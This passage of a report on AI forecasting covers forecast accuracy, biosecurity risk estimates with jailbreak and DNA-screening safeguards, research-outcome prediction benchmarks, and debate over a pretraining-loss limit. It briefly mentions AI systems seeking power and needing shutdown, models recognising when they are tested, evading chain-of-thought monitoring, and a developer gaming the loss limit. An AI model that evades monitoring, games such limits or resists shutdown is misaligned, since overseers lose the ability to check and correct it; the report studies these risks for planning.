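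There is little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study, forecasts of slow-changing political variables did better, with a Brier score of 0.07 over 25 years. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. But slow-changing variables are easier to forecast, and AI has not changed slowly.

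A planner can allow for this record by checking how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. In the simple example, the break-even median is 18 months. If a researcher's median is five years, the three-year project would still be the better choice even if that forecast were too long by a factor of two or three. If the median is two and a half years, an error of a factor of two would reverse the choice. The same error would reverse it at a median of five years if good follow-up projects raise the break-even point to four years. The nearer a forecast is to the break-even point, the stronger the case for splitting the work into stages, so that part of it is useful if the date comes early.

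### Whether forecasting deserves the effort

In 2022 a philanthropic fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk and of when AGI would arrive. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* objected that the money might draw people away from solving the problem, since even perfect predictions about AGI would not by themselves make it safer. The essay also doubts that timelines matter much when researchers choose between safety strategies. Technical plausibility probably matters more, and people learn whether a strategy is plausible by working on it.

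The cases above give this objection considerable support. Both interpretability teams learned from their own experiments and from new models. Sempere adds that forecasters have seldom asked questions tied to a decision. One Metaculus tournament on AI progress included a question on how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. Sempere suggests asking instead whether a particular safety agenda will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its support for an organisation.

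The best counterargument, from a reply to the essay, is that better estimates could redirect far more money than they cost. The fund was still deciding how much of its money should go to AI, and it might spend almost everything there if it came to believe that the risk was very high. According to another reply, forecasts of nuclear risk had already affected some decisions. Forecasting can also cover what advanced AI will be like, which helps with the nearsightedness Ord described. In 2014, a correct forecast that the leading systems would be language models would have helped safety researchers more than a correct date.

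The essay's author largely conceded the next day but kept a narrower claim, that forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to change that. This restates the value-of-information test. Moving a median forecast from ten years to eight would not help a researcher choose between the two example projects, but it might help a funder decide whether to start a 15-year programme.

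Forecasts are also getting much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Alexander, and AI systems can now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A laboratory could therefore ask AI systems every month for the chances that it has at least one year or three years before advanced AI arrives, for almost nothing. But the systems were tested on questions that were resolved within months, so their record is weak evidence that they can forecast a date several years away.

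## Forecasts of what a safeguard or an experiment would achieve

Some researchers ask forecasters what would happen if a government required a particular safeguard or a laboratory ran a particular experiment, rather than when advanced AI will arrive. The answers give a rough estimate of how much value the safeguard or experiment would add, which most trend studies don't provide. These estimates can mislead, because forecasters may confuse correlation with cause or all make the same mistake.

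### The risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether language models could help people cause an epidemic. The Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks and AI-biosecurity workshops, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

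The participants estimated the baseline annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that risk would change if AI gained particular abilities and if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
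| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models were measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers also had to keep their most advanced models closed so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. The law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and their DNA orders.

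In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the annual risk of an epidemic that would kill at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. Preventing AI from having the ability at all would lower it by 0.95 points, back to the baseline. By these estimates, a funder should prefer the safeguards unless preventing the ability costs hardly any more. The safeguards would avoid at least 850 expected deaths per year, which the funder can compare with their cost. Rising scores on virology tests could help predict when AI will gain the ability, but the funder could not use them to rank these options.

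The 1.5% estimate belongs to a different scenario, so comparing it with 0.4% would exaggerate what the safeguards achieve. A funder also needs to know what each safeguard would do alone. Suppose measures against jailbreaks alone would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.8%, and screening DNA orders alone would reduce it to 0.6%. Screening is then the better first step. With screening in place, measures against jailbreaks would remove only another 0.2 points, less than half of the 0.45 points they would remove alone.

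### A date missed by years

The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked how well AI already did on the virology test and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists in April 2025. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The Institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

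An error of this size matters because the expected benefit of a safeguard depends on how likely the danger is. The safeguards lower the expected risk by 0.085 points if the influenza scenario has a 10% chance, and by 0.68 points if it has an 80% chance. Someone who expects the ability to arrive later than it does could give the safeguards far too little money, even with a perfect estimate of how well they work.

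The conditional estimates remain usable even if the forecast of when AI would meet the condition was wrong. Since o3 reached the virology threshold, the median expert's figures imply a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But the experts may have expected an AI that could pass the test to be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was. If the test was easier for AI than they thought, passing it should have raised their estimates by less.

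*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has since reported that language models can enable people with limited biology training to perform at or above expert level. Its tasks take place on a computer, so they don't show whether half of non-experts could make a live virus.

The superforecasters gave similar estimates of the risk, but both groups also expected the listed abilities to arrive later than they did, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging more people's estimates reduces the effect of individual errors but not of shared ones. If half the variance in each expert's error comes from a source common to all of them, averaging 46 estimates is about as accurate as averaging two with unrelated errors. A planner would learn more by asking people who rely on different evidence, such as those who test the newest models.

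### When a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a safeguard may differ from a forecast of what the safeguard will cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D to illustrate this problem for futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by using betting markets that forecast the results of each option. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Someone betting on whether a stranger will die should therefore want to know the stranger's vitamin D level, even if vitamin D itself has no effect.

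The error can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and only the government knows which. The government usually requires DNA screening in dangerous years and usually doesn't in calm ones. Screening halves the risk of an epidemic in either kind of year.

| | Dangerous year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government requires screening | 80% | 20% |
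| Risk with screening | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risk without screening | 2% | 0.2% |

The average risk is 0.82% in years with screening (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1%), because 80% of those years are dangerous. It is 0.56% in years without screening (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2%), because only 20% of those are dangerous. A perfectly accurate forecaster who doesn't know which kind of year it is would therefore forecast a higher risk with screening than without it. A government that mistook this difference for the effect of screening would abolish a safeguard that halves the risk. The average risk would be 0.55% if the government always required screening and 1.1% if it never did.

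This is an example of confounding, in which a hidden factor, here the danger, affects both the decision and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses an election example to argue that confounding could lead a society governed by such markets to make wrong decisions.

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. If forecasters knew that the government would decide by coin toss, their accurate estimates would be the causal ones, 0.55% and 1.1%. A market can give forecasters a reason to estimate these numbers by cancelling all bets except those on randomised decisions. But the decision-maker has to be willing to act on the coin toss, and few governments would do that with a biosecurity law.

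Another remedy is to let people with inside information take part and to close the forecast just before the decision. In the example, someone who knew that the year was dangerous would compare 1% with 2%. A third is to let the market price alone determine the decision, so that nobody acts on hidden reasons. But then the rejected option is never tried, so nobody finds out whether the market was wrong about it.

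The epidemic study asked people to suppose that safeguards existed, which is closer to a causal question than a bet on real decisions is. Participants could still have assumed that other things differed too. An expert might suppose that a country with a screening law would also have better hospitals, and so overestimate the law's effect, or that the country passed the law after an attack, and so underestimate it. Question writers can reduce this ambiguity by stating why the safeguard exists, for example that a government adopted it for reasons unrelated to any new threat.

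The same problem affects the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Someone who expected expert-level virology after 2030 but saw it in early 2026 would take it as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than expected. Part of the rise may therefore reflect other dangerous abilities, which a safeguard limited to virology would not address.

### Scoring questions before forecasting them

Forecasters can answer only a few questions carefully, so the choice of questions matters too. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative about the risk from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and each person named earlier events that would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters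 then spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones.

The scoring compares a person's forecast before and after learning the answer. Suppose someone puts the risk at p and gives an event a probability of q. Their estimate of the risk would become r if the event happens and s if it doesn't. The score is

[q × K(r, p) + (1 − q) × K(s, p)] / H(p)

where

K(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

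H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

K measures how far the forecast moves, and H measures how uncertain the person was initially. The score is the share of that uncertainty the answer would remove on average. A question scores 0% if neither answer would change the forecast, and 100% if the answer would remove all the uncertainty.

One superforecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.1%. This person saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing many people from using their money, voting or moving freely. If that happened, the estimate would rise to 10%. The two possible updates have to average out to the original 0.1%, so the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if the event didn't happen. The calculation is then

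(0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015) / 0.0079 ≈ 0.25

The question scores 25%, even though the event is very unlikely. A question with even odds that would move the same person's estimate to 0.12% or 0.08% scores only about 0.25%. Many popular questions are like the second, likely to produce news but unlikely to change anyone's mind.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average than popular questions from forecasting websites, but the sample was very small. The question about AI restricting people's lives had an average score of 3.55%, nearly all of it from the superforecaster in the example. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Forecasts also changed considerably for other reasons. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and the follow-up survey in early 2024.

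A question with a high score identifies a useful warning sign, but that sign may be a poor target for action because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links between events to be causal. One of their better questions is whether developers will have to shut down an expensive AI after it starts seeking power. Experts would worry less if no such shutdown happened by 2050, but a law against shutdowns would guarantee that outcome and make the world more dangerous.

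The scores also measure changes in belief, not in decisions, so a question could score 25% and still be worthless to a funder who would make the same grants either way. It could be more useful to funders who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people in two camps, which put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views most. Two funders could similarly agree in advance which result would lead each of them to support a grant.

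### Predicting which research idea will work

A laboratory can check a forecast about an experiment by running the experiment, much sooner than it could check a forecast about extinction. Most of the evidence on such forecasts comes from capabilities research, though safety researchers could use the same methods to choose among defences.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied whether language models could predict which of two ideas from conference papers had done better on a set of tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance.

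The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing. Groups of five judged 45 pairs in their own fields, with each person spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the trained system scored 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it suggests that a laboratory shouldn't put much trust in a quick vote among its staff.

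Published papers make a rather easy test, because researchers seldom write up ideas that fail completely. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. Researchers had spent more than 100 hours on average implementing each idea, so good predictions could save a lot of work. The system got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

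A much smaller model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the researchers left out the closest comparisons, and a laboratory may often have to choose between ideas of similar quality.

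Knowing how much better one idea will do than another is more useful than knowing only which will do better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked newer models to predict how much a change to a program would improve or worsen its score. AI models proposed and made 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. To get a wide range of outcomes, the researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would worsen the score the other half.

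Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the idea it ranks first gives, on average, 70% (√0.49) of the best idea's gain over the average idea.

If a laboratory has 12 ideas whose results have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would on average beat the typical idea by about 1.63 points, but finding it for certain takes 12 experiments. Running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first gives about 1.14 points and takes one experiment. A laboratory can act on this estimate of marginal value, but it may be too optimistic if all the ideas are meant to help, since telling them apart is probably harder than spotting harmful ones.

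Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated large changes. When the actual improvement was 2 points, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But cautious predictions are sensible when a forecaster is unsure, and the same figures show that the forecasts were slightly too bold, because when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 point, the actual gain averaged about 0.8. The model could not tell in advance which promising ideas would be exceptional, and greater confidence would not fix that.

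A laboratory can also start an experiment and decide later whether to finish it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model's error was about a third of the error from assuming that the last observed value would stay the same. The model was only slightly better than a curve-fitting method that ignored the settings and code. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the language models had a much larger advantage.

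In a small test on groups of related pretraining runs, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run from each group to finish. The chosen runs ended very close to the best in their groups, and this approach used 34–43% less training than keeping whichever runs were ahead. But no method reliably identified the runs that would fail, which a laboratory would most like to stop.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

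Choosing a good experiment takes more than predicting the result of a given one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs a series of experiments and learns from the results. Its benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, which is always the same, writes and runs the code. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill.

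Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline. The models made six attempts at each task.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

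The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no such speed-up. The two measures can differ this much because late gains take a lot of compute. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the compute doubles. A model that scores 0.12 higher then matches what the expert would score with 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as much compute. The first measure may matter more to a company that has to pay for every run, and the second to one that needs the best possible result.

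Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. At the fitted pace, models would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030. Models have thus improved much faster at running a series of experiments than at predicting exact results.

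The tasks are easier to manage than most research because each provides a quick and reliable score. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld both the scoring method and the scores from two models. The models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it.

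TasteVal supports letting AI choose the next experiment once people have chosen a problem with a clear measure of success. Most decisions about research priorities involve choosing the problem, which TasteVal doesn't test.

### What happens to unlikely ideas

A laboratory that runs only the ideas most likely to succeed may miss the most valuable ones. Suppose idea A has a 60% chance of a gain of 1, and idea B has a 2% chance of a gain of 100. A would beat B about 59% of the time and lose to it 2% of the time. A system that predicts winners would correctly choose A, even though B's expected gain is 2 and A's is only 0.6. Predicting the size of the gain helps only if the forecaster can recognise a small chance of a very large gain. The models in Bansal and colleagues' study had trouble identifying exceptional ideas.

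The TasteVal results show little sign of such long shots. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. It found no components new to the research literature in these, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks themselves may favour combining known methods. An expert with 40 hours of computing and a score to improve has little reason to try something that will probably fail.

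Relying on predictions can also hide their mistakes. If a laboratory never runs the ideas its forecaster rejects, it can't learn how many would have worked, and a forecaster trained on its results will see fewer and fewer ideas of that kind. Randomisation helps with this, as it does with confounding, and is far easier to accept for an experiment than for a biosecurity law. In the example with 12 ideas, choosing at random for one run in ten would reduce the average gain from 1.14 points to about 1.03, but the laboratory would try some ideas its forecaster had rejected and get an unbiased measure of how often the forecaster was wrong.

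## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on frontier development

People can also use a trend to decide when research may go ahead, by agreeing beforehand to stop at a certain point on it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such an agreement based on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as models get better at predicting text. AI companies would choose a level of loss and not go below it until safety research had reached a stated milestone.

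That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. Any such plan needs a way to measure capability.

### The loss data and the proposed limit

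Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI therefore published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

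Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability reaches about half, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects current ways of checking models to get worse, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing or training them. Many of these checks rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One possible milestone is a successor to this kind of monitoring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements" and set further limits later. OpenAI employees quickly added that the proposal was not yet a specific rule.

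A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it also covers improvements in pretraining methods, whether people or AI systems made them. Under a compute limit, models can get better as methods improve.

### How a limit would direct research

Unlike chip makers, AI companies can go ahead before a needed solution exists, unless they agree to wait. Pachocki proposes such an agreement, and it would change which research is worth doing.

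Suppose a company could reach the limit in 6 months, but the monitoring milestone will take 18. The company would then have to wait a year. Each month saved on monitoring research, up to 12, would bring the next model forward by a month, while faster pretraining research would not bring it forward at all. Even a company that cared only about capabilities would have a reason to move people to safety research. If reaching the limit took 30 months instead, the milestone would come first and the company would have no such reason.

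Whether the limit constrains anyone therefore depends on how fast loss is falling. The table starts from a model with a loss of 0.76. The first and last rates are METR's estimates, and the middle one assumes that loss took four years to fall from 0.99 to 0.76.

| Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (2022–2025) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.058 (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 17 months |
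| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

If a milestone is 18 months away, a limit at 0.68 would cause no delay at the first rate, a one-month delay at the second and a one-year delay at the third.

The trend can't determine what the milestone should be, and that choice matters at least as much as the choice of measure. A company waiting to resume would favour whatever research met the agreed wording soonest, even if other research would reduce the danger more. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. If that is right, a demanding milestone would stop development indefinitely, and an easy one would let it continue without good evidence of safety.

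### Why loss began to fall faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll, a Swedish technology news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of roughly 4 to 10 times.

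Loss fell unevenly during the slower period. It dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a decrease that would take 3.6 years at the fitted rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

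Part of the pattern may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Newer models may also do well on this test because companies train them more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested models that anyone can download, and their losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection agreed closely. That makes a distortion from code less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's own models.

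Another possibility is that OpenAI's research and a postponed increase in scale took effect at the same time. OpenAI had cut back on pretraining compute for GPT-5. If its researchers kept finding better pretraining methods in the meantime, the next large runs would have combined several years of ideas with more compute. Progress would then appear to accelerate on the graph, but it would slow again once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

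Anthropic's data give this reading some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's account of METR's update, this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If so, Anthropic would have had less of a backlog to catch up on.

AI may also be speeding up pretraining research, in which case the faster pace could last or increase. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Knowing each model's training compute and start date would help separate these explanations. Researchers could then use a scaling law to estimate how much of the fall in loss came from compute, and attribute the rest to better methods or data. If compute explained most of the fall, an outside researcher should plan with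 something like the middle row of the table.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever models learn at that later stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, where AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

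| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss, about a month of progress at the slow rate of 2022–2025. They differ by 22 points on the index, about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites as Epoch AI's trend for the leading models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise score 130, 133 and 140 on the index at nearly equal loss.

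Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the measured loss through how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to some of the text, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder trick would be enough to get around a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only 1 in 22,000 to certain tokens that make up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 10, and the average rises to about 0.85. The developer would gain 0.09 of room under the limit without removing any ability that anyone needs. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most measures but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

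Companies' losses can't be compared directly, even if they report them honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 120, a tokenizer that splits it into 150 tokens gives an average of 0.8, and one that splits it into 200 gives 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. But each company also tests on its own code, so for now only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

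Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov estimated how much progress would still be possible by this route, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, so Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies.

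The slowdown could well be smaller. The companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would move people and compute to whatever work was still allowed. How much progress that would add depends on the marginal value of those extra people and compute, which past rates of progress don't measure. Ivanov adds that halving the pace would still be better than doing nothing and might be the right amount.

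Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on them with OpenAI and others. These measures track the dangers more closely, especially the second, since a monitoring milestone means little if AI can evade monitoring. But they also leave more room for argument, because companies would have to agree on the tests and on what to do when only one measure crosses its limit.

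Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute than model capability, because a company barred from training a more capable model can still accumulate better methods. Capabilities could then jump when the limit lifts or when someone steals those methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then shift compute from capabilities research to safety and serving customers. In its example, capabilities research drops from 64% of compute to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. Their plan would change research priorities directly,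 but an auditor would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and much safety work also makes models more useful.

### Why the measures disagree

Progress in pretraining loss and in capability scores has sped up at different times. Three of Epoch AI's four capability measures accelerated in 2024, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat. That loss began to fall steeply in 2026, but METR sees no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of its own capability index.

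According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested on 5 December that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively they use a long output to work through a problem. Better use of long outputs can raise test scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

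Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from better pretraining and 12 from better use of long outputs. In 2026, 12 come from pretraining and 2 from long outputs. The index rises at the same rate in both years, even though pretraining contributes six times as much in the second. If both sources then contributed 12 points a year, the index would rise by 24 points a year, and someone watching only the index would have had no warning.

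The explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR published it as a note with less review than its reports usually get. Epoch AI's fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, fits it fairly well. The test behind that measure allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so a model can gain less from working at length. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

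If METR's researchers are right, the disagreement matters to people who monitor models by reading their chain of thought. A model that improves by writing out more reasoning gives them more to read, while one that improves through pretraining may need to write less to solve the same problem. The ECI would be the same in both cases, but the second would make it more urgent to develop a successor to this kind of monitoring.

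### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Kaplan's third measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest for outsiders to observe. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to estimate it. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, training compute and test results, including those for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

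The figure comes mainly from AECI scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

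METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). With the 1.4 estimate, the same share gives about 1.3.

The blogger nostalgebraist disputes that coding agents caused the speed-up in Anthropic's ECI scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

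The two explanations lead to different plans. A new training method makes the trend line steeper, but the line may then stay straight, whereas gains from AI assistance could compound because each better model helps build the next. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so its disagreement with nostalgebraist is mostly about what has happened since.

### Decisions that depend on private data

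Outsiders can't settle that argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have ended the dispute.

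*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that the points also fit a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. With so few points, a jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart.

The missing evidence could affect which projects a safety researcher chooses. Suppose a researcher believes a dangerous capability is three years away at the old pace of progress. It would be 2.1 years away at 1.4 times that pace and 1.6 years away at 1.9 times. A two-year project would finish in time at the lower estimate but not at the higher one, so the researcher needs to know which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic has the best evidence. A six-month project would finish in time at either pace, so the researcher could start it without that evidence.

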